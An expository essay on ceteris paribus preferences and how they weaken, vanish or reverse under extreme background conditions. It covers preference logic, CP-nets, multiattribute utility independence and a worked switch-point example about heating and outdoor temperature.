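# Ceteris paribus preferences and their reversal under extreme background conditions

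## What "other things equal" means in a preference

A ceteris paribus preference is a preference for one thing over another, given that everything else is equal or normal. The Latin phrase means "other things being equal", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces its use in economics to Petrus Olivi in 1295 and names William Petty, in 1662, as probably the first to use it in an English publication. People seldom say the words when they talk about what they want, but they nearly always mean them. Decision theorists, who study how people choose and how they ought to, have to ask how far such a preference can guide anyone when other things are not equal, or are far from normal.

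When a person decides whether to walk or run home, how tired they are matters, and so perhaps do their health, the looks they would get from passers-by, and the friend who is due at the house at six. These are foreground variables, the features the person compares when stating the preference. Countless other facts have no bearing on the choice, such as Sweden's gross domestic product, the worldwide number of malaria deaths, and the distance from Earth to the space probe Voyager 2. These are background variables, which the person leaves unmentioned and treats as irrelevant.

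The person need not know the values of the background variables. They go home at the same pace whether they believe that malaria kills thousands of people a year or millions. But if malaria had killed 99.999% of humanity, or Sweden's GDP had dropped to zero overnight, their choice would no longer depend only on how tired their legs were. If Voyager 2 were about to land on their head, they would run. All three cases lie outside the standard range, which is the set of background values a person takes for granted when judging. A background reversal is a change in which of two options a person prefers, caused by a change in a background variable. The falling probe would cause one in somebody who would otherwise have walked. A catastrophe on the scale of the malaria case would surely affect the choice too, but it isn't obvious whether the survivor would hurry or dawdle.

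Nobody writes the standard range down. The walker has never listed the background variables and could not list them all. An observer is in a worse position, because even a thousand ordinary evenings spent watching the walker would not show where the range ends. This matters for anyone who writes a value specification, meaning any explicit statement of what counts as better. One example is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. If its author builds it from rankings that people gave under ordinary conditions, it is reliable only under those conditions, and the numbers do not show where those conditions end.

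### Equal or normal

People use "other things equal" for two different claims. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) distinguishes them and then builds a formal logic for one of them. On the equality reading, a preference holds at every setting of the background variables, as long as the setting is the same for both options. In the paper's example, someone prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, whether or not they have boots. They would also rather have an umbrella and boots than a raincoat and no boots, but this doesn't count against the preference because the comparison changes the footwear as well as the rain gear.

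On the normality reading, the preference holds when the background variables are normal, and the speaker claims nothing about other cases. Suppose someone prefers red wine to white unless they are eating fish. Fish is a defeater, a background condition under which the stated preference no longer holds. A host who has heard only "I prefer red" can safely pour red with beef but has to ask when serving fish, because the normality reading leaves that case open and does not imply that the guest would want white.

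The preference for red wine over white fails the equality reading because, with the dish held fixed as fish, the drinker prefers white. Van Benthem and colleagues loosely describe this reading as a bundle of normality claims, under which the drinker would have to prefer red both with fish and without it. That makes it much stronger than the normality reading and much easier to refute, since one counterexample is enough. The preference for walking home also fails, because it reverses in at least one background, the one with the falling space probe. Probably very few everyday preferences satisfy the equality reading over every conceivable background. Everyday preferences satisfy it over some set of backgrounds that the speaker or theorist has in mind.

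The normality reading has the opposite weakness, because it can make a preference too safe from refutation. Somebody has to say what is normal, and the logic of van Benthem and colleagues neither supplies the normal conditions nor guides their choice. There may be infinitely many, or the speaker may not know them all. Philosophers of science have met the same difficulty with laws that hold only "other things being equal". A thread breaks under a weight greater than it can bear, unless a magnet cancels the pull. One can add "and there is no magnet" to the law, but some further interference is always possible, and Canfield and Lehrer argued in 1961 that trying to list them all leads to an infinite regress. Critics conclude that such laws have no testable content. Similarly, if a speaker may blame every failure of "I prefer red" on an abnormal meal, no prediction follows from the statement.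 The wine drinker avoids this problem by naming the exception in advance with "unless it's fish", but the walker has no such list to offer.

According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls stability or invariance theories of laws, universal laws hold under all counterfactual suppositions, while the laws of biology or economics hold under a limited range of them, so the difference is one of degree. Preferences can be treated the same way. One can ask how far the background can change before a preference no longer holds, instead of whether the preference is "really" ceteris paribus. The first question at least has an answer that someone could look for.

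### When only the question changes

People can also switch which of two options they prefer only because the question is asked differently, which is called a procedural reversal. The classic demonstration is Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), which used pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value (the average payoff over many plays). In one pair, the "P bet" gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the "$ bet" gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The P bet is worth $3.95 on average and the $ bet $3.94. The researchers asked 173 male undergraduates which bet in each pair they would rather play, and about an hour later asked them the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

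Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they had chosen the P bet, later putting a higher price on the $ bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never showed it. Students rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs where they reversed as in the pairs where they did not, so indifference does not explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that the big prize dominates the price but not the choice because a person setting a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downward, while a person choosing between two bets has no such starting point.

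Those students were only imagining the bets. In a smaller experiment, 14 others played for real money with a roulette wheel, after long instructions and repeated chances to change their minds. They still chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher in 32% of responses, against 5% for the reverse combination. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

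Later work clarified the role of the procedure. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) inferred how much each person valued a bet from their repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. Most of the reversals vanished, and those that remained were small. When the same people stated their values directly, the usual strong pattern returned.

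Like a change of response scale, a switch between judging options side by side and judging them one at a time can produce the effect. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews studies of this switch. In one study, participants played a homeowner settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw two settlements together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

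In another study, all participants set a salary for a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5; the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Participants who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades. Hsee and colleagues explain this reversal by the difficulty of judging some features in isolation, since few people know whether 70 programs is a lot until they can compare it with 10.

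The programmer case is borderline, because seeing the candidates side by side does teach the employer something. But it changes nothing about either candidate, so the case belongs with the procedural ones. To keep procedural and background reversals apart, a study of background reversals has to ask the same question under each set of conditions. If people choose between two options under ordinary conditions but price them under extreme ones, a flip in the ranking may be due entirely to the change of question.

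### Why a background reversal can be reasonable

The wine drinker's preference reverses without the inconsistency of preferring A to B and also B to A. "Red wine" and "white wine" are only parts of outcomes, and the complete outcomes include the food. A consistent person might rank the four complete outcomes, from best to worst, as red with beef, white with fish, white with beef, and red with fish. In this one fixed ranking, red beats white if the dish is beef and loses if it is fish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a standard way of building this into the theory, in which preferences between complete, mutually exclusive alternatives come first and looser preferences, such as the one for red wine, derive from them.

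The same entry gives a subtler case, in which a dinner guest can take an apple or go without dessert. The apple is the last piece of fruit in the basket, so she politely goes without. She would have taken it if there had also been an orange. The orange changes what taking the apple amounts to, because without it she would be taking the last piece of fruit. Her choices therefore only appear to violate a common axiom of rational choice, which says that removing an option nobody picks should make no difference.

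This defence can be stretched until no behaviour counts as inconsistent. With some ingenuity, one could say that the students in the betting experiment also faced different outcomes, "the P bet when choosing" and "the P bet when selling". The redescription therefore has to pick out a difference that the person cares about. The drinker can point to the fish and the guest to the empty basket, but the student who chose one bet and put the higher price on the other has no such difference to point to, since the odds and payoffs were the same both times. Lichtenstein and Slovic said that "one need not call this behavior irrational", and drew the narrower conclusion that expected utility theory, on which people pick the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, describes such decisions badly. Some background reversals are not sensible either, since a frightened person may run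 when walking would be safer, but a reversal by itself does not show that someone's preferences are inconsistent.

### Weaker, gone or reversed

A preference can fail outside its standard range in three ways. It can weaken, as when the drinker would pay $5 extra for red with beef but only $1 extra with chicken. It can disappear, so that with some dish the drinker would pay nothing extra for either wine. Or it can reverse, as with the fish. Someone who always pours red may overpay in the first case but does no other harm, loses nothing in the second, and gives the drinker the worse option every time in the third. Where the strength of the preference varies smoothly with a background variable, it passes through zero before it reverses, and the value of the variable at which the preference changes direction is the switch point.

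A preference can disappear in two ways. The drinker may find the two wines equally good, or may be unable to compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Extreme background conditions seem likely to make people unable to compare options fairly often, and a questionnaire that requires an answer will record this inability as a preference.

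Weakening is harder to measure than reversal. A ranking gives the order of the options but not the margin between them, so a preference could weaken almost to nothing without changing the ranking. Decision theorists measure strength with lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. If the drinker finds a guaranteed glass of white wine exactly as good as a 90% chance of red and a 10% chance of water, then white is nine-tenths of the way from water to red in the drinker's preferences. Survey percentages alone don't measure strength. If the share of people choosing red falls from 80% to 55% when the dish changes, at least a quarter of all the people surveyed have stopped choosing red, but everyone's preference could have weakened without changing the share.

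People also sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same small gambles on up to 14 occasions. One gamble carried a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a varying prize. One participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted at 16 cents, but in between he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused, so he had no exact switch point. One changed answer is therefore poor evidence of a reversal, and a consistent change across repeated questions is much better evidence.

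The evidence is uneven in these respects. Logic and measurement theory can establish what a person's values must be like if no change in background conditions would reverse a ranking, but not whether anyone has such values. Thought experiments can consider conditions that no researcher could create, but they usually indicate only the direction of a preference. Surveys and laboratory studies, such as those on illness or hunger, record what people say or do over a much narrower range of conditions. Public bodies that put a money value on lives or future benefits have to decide what to do when a case falls outside the conditions their figures assume. Researchers can also change a condition that stayed constant throughout an AI system's training and observe which outcome the system then pursues.

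## The logic of preferences with everything else equal or normal

In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright turned the equality reading into a rule of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) sets out the five principles behind his system. Two of them are unsurprising: nobody strictly prefers p to q and also q to p, and anyone who prefers p to q and q to r also prefers p to r. The principle that deals with background variables is amplification. If p ≻ q means "p is better than q", it reads:

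p ≻ q if and only if (p and r) ≻ (q and r), and (p and not-r) ≻ (q and not-r)

Here r is any fact that appears in neither p nor q. In words, p is better than q only if p is better when r is true on both sides and also when r is false on both sides.

In the raincoat example, amplification splits the preference into two comparisons. The person must prefer the raincoat to the umbrella when they would have boots with either one, and also when they would have boots with neither. Van Benthem and colleagues point out that, without amplification, losing the boots would reverse the preference.

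The same splitting applies to every other unmentioned fact. One fact gives two comparisons, two facts give four, and ten give 1,024, and the person must prefer the raincoat in all of them. One of the ten facts might be that the air temperature is 45 °C, when walking in a raincoat could cause heatstroke. If the person would then rather have the umbrella, some of the 1,024 comparisons fail. By amplification, they do not prefer the raincoat to the umbrella at all, even on a cool day in April. Von Wright calls a preference that holds in every comparison "unconditional", so one extreme exception shows that a preference is not unconditional.

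The restriction on r is needed because, if r could be p itself, the rule would compare "p and not-p", which is impossible, with "q and not-p". Logicians normally allow any sentence to take the place of a letter, but amplification fails when they do. Many later systems keep von Wright's other principles but drop this one. Many researchers have instead built the condition that everything else is equal into the meaning of a preference statement.

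### Which things have to be equal

Sven Ove Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) opens with a conversation in which Hansson told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price, not that every round table is better than every square one.

Hansson derives such a preference from a ranking of more complete alternatives. Suppose the couple care about whether a table is round or square, oak or pine, and cheap or expensive. Each of the eight resulting alternatives specifies only these three features, so it is complete for the purposes of this conversation, whereas a possible world would specify everything else too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences connects these smaller alternatives with Herbert Simon's view of bounded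 rationality, on which people reason with limited information and attention.

"A dog is better than a cat" is ambiguous, because one can have both, and someone who already has a cat may mean that they would like a dog as well. Hansson's first approximation is to compare p without q to q without p, which here means a dog and no cat against a cat and no dog. This fails if p implies q, since nobody can own an oak table without owning a table. In that case p is compared with q without p, so an oak table is compared with a table of some other wood.

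Four round tables and four square ones make 16 pairs, and Hansson uses a "representation function" to select the relevant ones. For "other things equal", a natural function selects the four pairs that match in both wood and price. Round is at least as good as square if the round table is at least as good in every selected pair. Hansson suggests that the function could depend on how similar the two alternatives are.

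An extreme condition can drop out of this derivation at two points. It may be missing from the alternatives. For example, if nobody asked how wide the room is, no alternative describes a round table that blocks the door. Or it may be included in the alternatives, but the function skips the pairs in which it occurs. The equality and normality readings differ only in which matched pairs the function picks. Picking all of them gives the equality reading, and picking only those with ordinary rooms gives something close to the normality reading.

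In 1994, Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman proposed a similar treatment that divides outcomes into equivalence classes. Two outcomes belong to the same class if they agree on everything that has to be equal in the context, and the theorist compares outcomes only within a class. The raincoat example has two classes, one with boots and one without. The table example has four, each with a round table and a square one.

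Deciding whether two outcomes belong to the same class can be difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who prefers red wine to white, unless the red is poisonous and the white is not. Because only one glass contains poison, a theorist can put the two outcomes in different classes, and the man's preference for red still holds.

Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, defends a harder case in a similar way. In Greek myth, Artemis demands that Agamemnon sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. The philosopher Bermúdez holds that Agamemnon can reasonably prefer following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and also prefer failing them to murdering his daughter, although he knows that following Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Lau replies that these preferences are general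 and hold with other things equal, so they do not form a cycle. Agamemnon can prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter, other things equal, and still decide to sacrifice her, because sparing her would also mean defying Artemis.

This defence can protect a preference from almost any evidence against it. Suppose someone on the fifth floor prefers the lift to the stairs when leaving the building, but would take the stairs in a fire. If the only thing that has to be equal is whether there is a fire, then taking the lift in a fire and taking the stairs in a fire fall in the same class, and the person's choice of the stairs refutes the preference on the equality reading. If the risk of dying has to be equal too, the two outcomes fall in different classes, because the lift is more dangerous in a fire, and the fire no longer counts as an exception. Every sensible reversal depends on some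 difference like this between the outcomes, so a long enough list of things that must be equal would leave no reversals.

It is reasonable to include only facts that the choice does not affect, such as whether the building is on fire. By that standard, the poison is also a real exception, because the red wine is poisonous whether or not the man drinks it. Artemis's demand is an exception for the same reason. The general preferences for red wine and for sparing the daughter are then false on the equality reading. Lau's defence still works on the normality reading, which fits his description of such preferences as "defeasible and not absolute".

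### The equality reading as a formula

Van Benthem and colleagues adopt Doyle and Wellman's classes and make the list of things that must be equal part of the formal language. Their models consist of states, which are complete ways things could be, and a ranking of the states from worse to better. The Greek letter Γ (gamma) stands for the set of statements that must be equal. They then define two relations between states:

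- w ≡Γ v means that w and v agree on every statement in Γ.
- w ⊴Γ v means that v is at least as good as w, and that w and v agree on every statement in Γ.

To define a preference for p over q, they let cp(p, q) be the set of basic facts that neither p nor q mentions. With the letters arranged so that p is the better option, their definition is:

[∅](p → [cp(p, q)]≤ not-q)

The symbol [∅] means "in every state", because nothing has to be equal when the list is empty. [cp(p, q)]≤ means "in every state that is at least as good as this one and agrees with it on all the unmentioned facts". The whole formula means that, wherever p is true, q is false in every state that is at least as good and otherwise the same. For the person on the fifth floor, this means that no outcome with the stairs is at least as good as an otherwise identical outcome with the lift.

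Amplification follows from this definition. A single extreme exception is as damaging as it was for von Wright. Because the formula covers every state, it is false throughout the model if the stairs are at least as good as the lift in even one pair of states with a fire. The definition also assumes that the person can compare any two states, which is doubtful for very unfamiliar ones.

Mentioning a background fact changes a preference claim, because that fact no longer has to be equal for both options. "A raincoat is better than an umbrella" therefore does not imply that a raincoat is better than an umbrella with boots, even though an umbrella with boots is one kind of umbrella. The second statement mentions boots, so it covers a raincoat without boots against an umbrella with boots, and it is false. For the same reason, a preference for p over q and another for q over r do not always imply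 a preference for p over r. The inference is safe if the same facts stay equal throughout, but each new pair of options can change which facts must be equal.

Van Benthem and colleagues also apply their language to game theory. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium. A strategy is strictly dominant if it is better than the alternatives whatever the others do. Driving on the right is not strictly dominant, because it is worse than driving on the left when everyone else drives on the left. An equilibrium requires a player's preference to hold only for the strategies the others are using, while strict dominance requires it to hold for every strategy they could use. Watching drivers in a single country would support only the claim that their behavior is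 an equilibrium.

Van Benthem and colleagues give a complete set of axioms only for finite lists of things that must be equal, but people who say "other things equal" rarely have a finite list in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case of arbitrary infinite lists was still open in 2025.

### The normality reading as a formula

Let C be a finite list of normal conditions. On the normality reading, van Benthem and colleagues write the preference for the lift as:

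(stairs and C) ≤ (lift and C)

The formula means that, among outcomes in which all the conditions in C hold, every outcome with the lift is at least as good as every outcome with the stairs. If C contains "there is no fire", the comparison excludes outcomes with a fire, so the formula neither rules out nor predicts taking the stairs in a fire.

Taken literally, the formula is too strong even without a fire, because it compares every normal lift ride with every normal walk downstairs. It fails if the person would rather walk down on the day they win the lottery than take the lift on the day they lose their job. To capture what the speaker meant, the theorist can have C also fix whether the person wins the lottery or loses their job, or can require that the normal cases compared be otherwise equal. An everyday preference probably combines the two readings and holds when other things are both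 normal and equal.

With a finite list of conditions, we can also count the normality claims that make up the equality reading. If the only condition is "no fire", there are two claims: the lift is better than the stairs when there is no fire, and it is better than the stairs when there is one. With two separate conditions, such as no fire and no power cut, there are four claims, one for each combination. If a person takes the stairs in a fire, at least one of these claims is false, but the claim about normal days remains true.

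One way to do without the list C, which the logic does not provide, is to rank outcomes twice, by how good and by how normal they are. Craig Boutilier proposed an account of this kind in 1994, and Jérôme Lang, Leendert van der Torre and Emil Weydert proposed another in a 2003 paper on hidden uncertainty in desires. In a simple version, someone prefers p to q if the most normal outcomes with p are better than the most normal outcomes with q.

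The person on the fifth floor might rank four outcomes, from best to worst, as lift without fire, stairs without fire, stairs with fire, and lift with fire. They also regard both outcomes without fire as more normal than both outcomes with fire. When asked which way down they prefer, they compare the most normal lift outcome with the most normal stairs outcome and choose the lift. If they then learn that the building is on fire, only the two outcomes with fire remain, so they prefer the stairs. The preference reverses without needing an explicit exception for fire.

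A ranking by goodness is more informative about an extreme condition than a list of normal conditions is, but only if the ranking already covers that condition. Someone who has watched the person leave work on ordinary days has learned how the person ranks the two outcomes without a fire, but nothing about the two with a fire.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lang and van der Torre's 2008 system uses separate symbols for what is normal and what someone prefers. In their example, a person wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the cook used old fish, and then wants not to eat it. The original desire depended on an unstated belief that the fish was fresh. One of their eight postulates is that learning something one already expected does not change a preference, so only a surprise can reverse it. If that is right, someone who was never surprised would never learn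 from experience which conditions reverse their preferences.

However, a normality ranking doesn't show how much less normal one situation is than another. It places a fire below an ordinary day, whether fires happen every year or every thousand years. That is enough for someone who already knows whether there is a fire, but not for someone who must choose between a flat near the lift and one near the stairs without knowing whether there will be one.

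### Writing the exceptions down

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, deal with exceptions by listing them. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a diagram with one node for each variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the value of the first can affect which value of the second the person prefers, and the first is then a "parent" of the second. Each variable also has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values. For the lift, the network has two variables and one arrow, from the fire to the way down:

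| Variable | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | None | No fire over fire |
| Way down | No fire | Lift over stairs |
| Way down | Fire | Stairs over lift |

Each row is a ceteris paribus preference on the equality reading, because it holds whatever values the other variables take. The exception for fire has its own row, so it does not refute any other row.

To compare two outcomes, one looks for a series of improving flips. An improving flip changes the value of one variable to a better one, according to the row that applies, and leaves everything else alone. Starting from the worst outcome in the lift example, the flips are:

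1. From "fire, lift" to "fire, stairs", because the stairs are better in a fire.
2. From "fire, stairs" to "no fire, stairs", because no fire is better than fire.
3. From "no fire, stairs" to "no fire, lift", because the lift is better when there is no fire.

Each flip shows that the new outcome is better than the old one, so together the flips rank all four outcomes. A flip is a step in a proof, and the second flip does not imply that anybody can put the fire out. If the building really is on fire, one fixes that value first and then finds the best way down, which is the stairs.

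People treat background variables as irrelevant, but Boutilier and colleagues also found that no one can consistently be indifferent to a variable that reverses one of their preferences. Suppose someone prefers the lift on weekdays and the stairs at weekends, and says they don't care what day it is, other things equal. Then the lift on a weekday is better than the stairs on a weekday, which are exactly as good as the stairs at the weekend. Those are better than the lift at the weekend, which is exactly as good as the lift on a weekday. The lift on a weekday would have to be better than itself, so no consistent ranking fits what the person said. They must care about the day when they take the lift, when they take the stairs, or both.

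### What the network costs and what it leaves out

CP-nets save a lot of work when few variables interact. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 possible outcomes. If they form a chain, in which each variable depends only on the one before it, the tables need only 19 rows, one for the first variable and two for each of the other nine. But if a preference depends on k yes-or-no parents, its table has 2^k rows. With ten parents, such as fire, flood, power cut and heavy luggage, the preference between lift and stairs alone needs 1,024 rows, and with 20 it needs more than a million. Listing every extreme condition that could reverse the preference would soon make the table unusable.

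Finding the best outcome is easy in a network without loops, because each variable can be set to its best value in turn, starting with the parents. Proving that one outcome is better than another can be much harder, since it may require a long search for improving flips in which the same variable changes back and forth. For tree-shaped networks of yes-or-no variables, Boutilier and colleagues give a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of variables. For a wider class, in which at most one chain of arrows leads from any variable to any other, they prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows.

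Groups add further difficulty. In *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018) studied groups in which each member has their own network. Checking whether a majority prefers one outcome to another is NP-complete in the networks they consider. Checking whether any outcome exists that no majority would exchange for another is harder, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory.

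Ceteris paribus statements leave some comparisons undecided. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers meat to fish as the main course, the preferred soup depends on the main course, and the preferred wine depends on the soup. The tables do not determine whether meat with the wrong soup and the wrong wine is better than fish with the right soup and the right wine. A failure in a parent variable counts for more than a failure in one variable that depends on it, but the tables leave open whether it counts for more than failures in two. McGeachie and Doyle give algorithms that turn ceteris paribus statements into numerical utility functions, which rank the options even in cases the original statements left undecided.

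The most serious limitation for extreme conditions is that the network can't account for variables nobody listed. By definition, the ranking of a variable's values depends only on its parents. If whoever built the lift network did not think of floods, the row for "no fire" still applies when the ground floor is under water, and anyone who follows the network takes the lift, just as they would on a dry day. On the normality reading, by contrast, a preference for the lift would not settle what to do in a flood, and a cautious person would know to ask.

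This matters less where the designer controls all the variables. Boutilier and colleagues describe software that uses a CP-net to lay out a medical record with six components, including scans, X-rays and doctors' notes. Whether to show an X-ray depends on how the record displays the CT scan, and so on down the network. The designer can list every component and every way of displaying it, but nobody can list all the conditions under which a person might leave a building.

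One could try to learn the tables from data instead of writing them by hand. *Conditional independence and graphical models for rankings* (2026) addresses the related problem of fitting a network of probabilities to a sample of rankings. The method estimates each probability from how often a pattern occurs in the sample, with a separate convention for combinations of parent values that never occur. Choosing the variables is also difficult, because a network's fit to the data is a misleading guide. A network with no variables treats all rankings as the same result and gives that result a probability of one, so it fits any sample perfectly. The paper leaves a better criterion to future work.

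A CP-net learned from people's choices would have a similar problem with extremes. A sample of people leaving their offices may contain thousands of ordinary days and no fires. There would then be plenty of evidence for the "no fire" row, but the "fire" row would depend entirely on the learning method's assumptions about cases missing from the data.

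## When the background can reverse a ranking

A fire is a yes-or-no condition, so a CP-net can give it its own row. Temperature and wealth vary by degrees, and a table can't list every value. Decision analysts, who build numerical models of people's preferences to help them choose, handle such variables with a formula that turns an outcome's attributes, such as price, size or temperature, into a single score. The formula's shape determines whether a change in the background can reverse a ranking and, if so, how many times.

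### Independence for sure outcomes and for gambles

Preferential independence means that the ranking of the foreground options is the same at every fixed level of the background variables. Let x and x′ be any two levels of a foreground attribute X, and z and z′ any two levels of a background attribute Z. Then X is preferentially independent of Z when:

(x, z) ≽ (x′, z) if and only if (x, z′) ≽ (x′, z′)

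The symbol ≽ means "is at least as good as". The condition applies the equality reading to every pair of levels of X at once. Pay is preferentially independent of commuting time for anyone who prefers more pay to less however long the journey. One attribute can be preferentially independent of another without the reverse being true. In the lift example, having no fire is better than having one whether the person takes the lift or the stairs, but the ranking of lift and stairs depends on whether there is a fire.

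People find it hard to compare outcomes that differ in many ways, so, as *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) explains, it is useful to fix most attributes at set values and rank the levels of the few that remain. The resulting order may depend on the values chosen, so analysts often have to assume preferential independence, which means that the order would be the same whatever the fixed values were.

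Someone can keep the same ranking of sure outcomes and still change their mind about gambles. Suppose a salesperson always prefers more pay to less, with or without a mortgage. Offered either $50,000 for certain or an even chance of $30,000 and $80,000, they gamble if they own their home outright and take the fixed salary if they have a mortgage. Their pay is preferentially independent of the mortgage, but it fails a stronger condition, utility independence, which requires preferences between lotteries over X to be the same at every level of Z. Ralph Keeney introduced this condition in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, and his 1976 book with Howard Raiffa made it a standard tool. If it holds, the utility function has the form:

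u(x, z) = l(z) + d(z)h(x), with d(z) positive

The background can raise, lower, stretch or flatten the whole curve h(x), but it can't change the order of any two lotteries over x. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) describes judgments of utility independence as "fairly natural and common", which is plausible within the standard range.

### Additive and multiplicative functions

An additive value function has the form v(x, z) = f(x) + g(z). Moving from x to x′ changes the score by f(x′) − f(x), whatever the background z. So no background can reverse the ranking of x and x′ or, if the scores measure strength of preference, weaken the preference.

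Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, when at least three attributes matter and preferences are continuous, an additive function can represent those preferences if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others. For a flat described by rent, size and distance from work, the extra rent a tenant would pay for another room must be the same near work and far away, and the corresponding condition must hold for the other pairs. In 1968 W. M. Gorman showed that if two overlapping groups of attributes each pass this test, the groups formed by combining them generally pass too, so fewer groups need to be checked.

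Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, objects to the simplest additive function, in which each attribute has a constant weight, because it implies that the money needed to compensate for losing a given amount of air is the same however much air is left. A curved additive function avoids this absurdity because its function for air can be steep when air is scarce. But it still implies that the value of a given amount of air does not depend on the levels of the other attributes.

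A multiplicative value function has the form v(x, z) = f(x)g(z), so moving from x to x′ changes the value by [f(x′) − f(x)]g(z). The preference weakens as g(z) falls toward zero, disappears where g(z) is zero, and reverses where g(z) is negative. In one of Abbas's examples, adapted from Ronald Howard, V = xy^η, where x is consumption, y is health on a scale from 0 (instant painless death) to 1 (current health), and η sets the trade-off between them. Extra consumption adds nothing at y = 0, but it never lowers the value because y cannot be negative.

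While both factors are positive, xy^η ranks sure outcomes exactly as the additive function ln x + η ln y does, so we can't use ordinary choices without risk to distinguish the two forms. This equivalence fails when a factor reaches zero or changes sign.

Another of Abbas's examples, a value function for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, has factors that do change sign. The factor for peanut butter is proportional to p(2p* − p), where p is its thickness and p* the ideal thickness. It is highest at p* and negative when p exceeds 2p*. The jelly has a similar factor, and the bread and the ratio of peanut butter to jelly have one each. If both fillings are three times as thick as the ideal, and the bread and the ratio are at their best values, the two negative factors multiply to a positive number and the formula makes the sandwich worth nine times as much as the ideal one. Nobody would use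 the formula for such a sandwich, but the formula itself sets no limit on thickness.

Utility functions for gambles can have the same problem. If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) explains, only two forms are possible. With two attributes, both are cases of:

u(x, z) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(z) + (1 − a₁ − a₂)u₁(x)u₂(z)

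Here u₁ and u₂ run from 0 at the worst level the analyst asked about to 1 at the best. If a₁ + a₂ = 1, the last term vanishes and the function is additive. Otherwise it is multiplicative, and the coefficient of u₁(x) is a₁ + (1 − a₁ − a₂)u₂(z). With a₁ = 0.7 and a₂ = 0.6, this coefficient falls from 0.7 to 0.4 as u₂(z) rises from 0 to 1, so the ranking of x doesn't change within the range the analyst asked about. If the same formula holds beyond that range, the coefficient reaches zero when u₂(z) is about 2.33 and then turns negative.

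Peter Fishburn and Keeney prove a general result of this kind in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, under a looser condition that permits reversals. If utility has no upper or lower limit, then in the forms they derive, either preferences over some attributes reverse or the function is additive. A multiplicative function of two attributes is, apart from a constant, the product of one factor for x and one for z. Without limits on utility, this product takes both positive and negative values, so at least one factor must also take both. Where that factor changes sign, the ranking of the other attribute reverses. An analyst who wants to rule out reversals over an unlimited range therefore has to assume an additive function, which excludes any interaction between the attributes.

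### Deriving a switch point

The coefficient in the last example is a constant plus a multiple of the background, which is the simplest way for a preference to reverse. Suppose that one more unit of x is worth a + bz. The value function is then:

v(x, z) = (a + bz)x + g(z)

The term g(z) is whatever the background contributes by itself. It is the same for both options at any fixed z, so it cancels. The product bxz is the interaction. If b is zero, the function is additive and an extra unit is always worth a. If b is not zero, an extra unit is worth nothing when a + bz = 0, so the switch point is:

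z* = −a/b

On one side of z* more x is better, and on the other side less is.

If a house's occupants value each unit of heating at 20 − T, where T is the outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius, then a is 20, b is −1, and the switch point is 20 degrees.

| Outdoor temperature (°C) | Value of one more unit of heating |
|---|---|
| −5 | +25 |
| 10 | +10 |
| 15 | +5 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 35 | −15 |

Suppose a researcher records the household's choices only on days between −5 and 15 degrees, when heating is free. The household always picks more heating over less. A model without the interaction, such as v = 15x, fits all of these choices, and so would the same model with any other positive coefficient. At 35 degrees the model still ranks the largest amount of heating highest, although each unit makes the household worse off by 15. Recording more choices on the same days would not help, because the true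 function and the wrong one rank those options identically.

The interaction isn't visible in these rankings because they depend only on whether 20 − T is positive. The researcher can learn more without waiting for a hot day by charging for the heating. If the values in the table are in dollars and a unit costs $10, the household buys heating only below 10 degrees. At $8, it buys heating only below 12 degrees. Each dollar off the price raises the switch point by one degree, which suggests that the household would stop wanting even free heating at 20 degrees.

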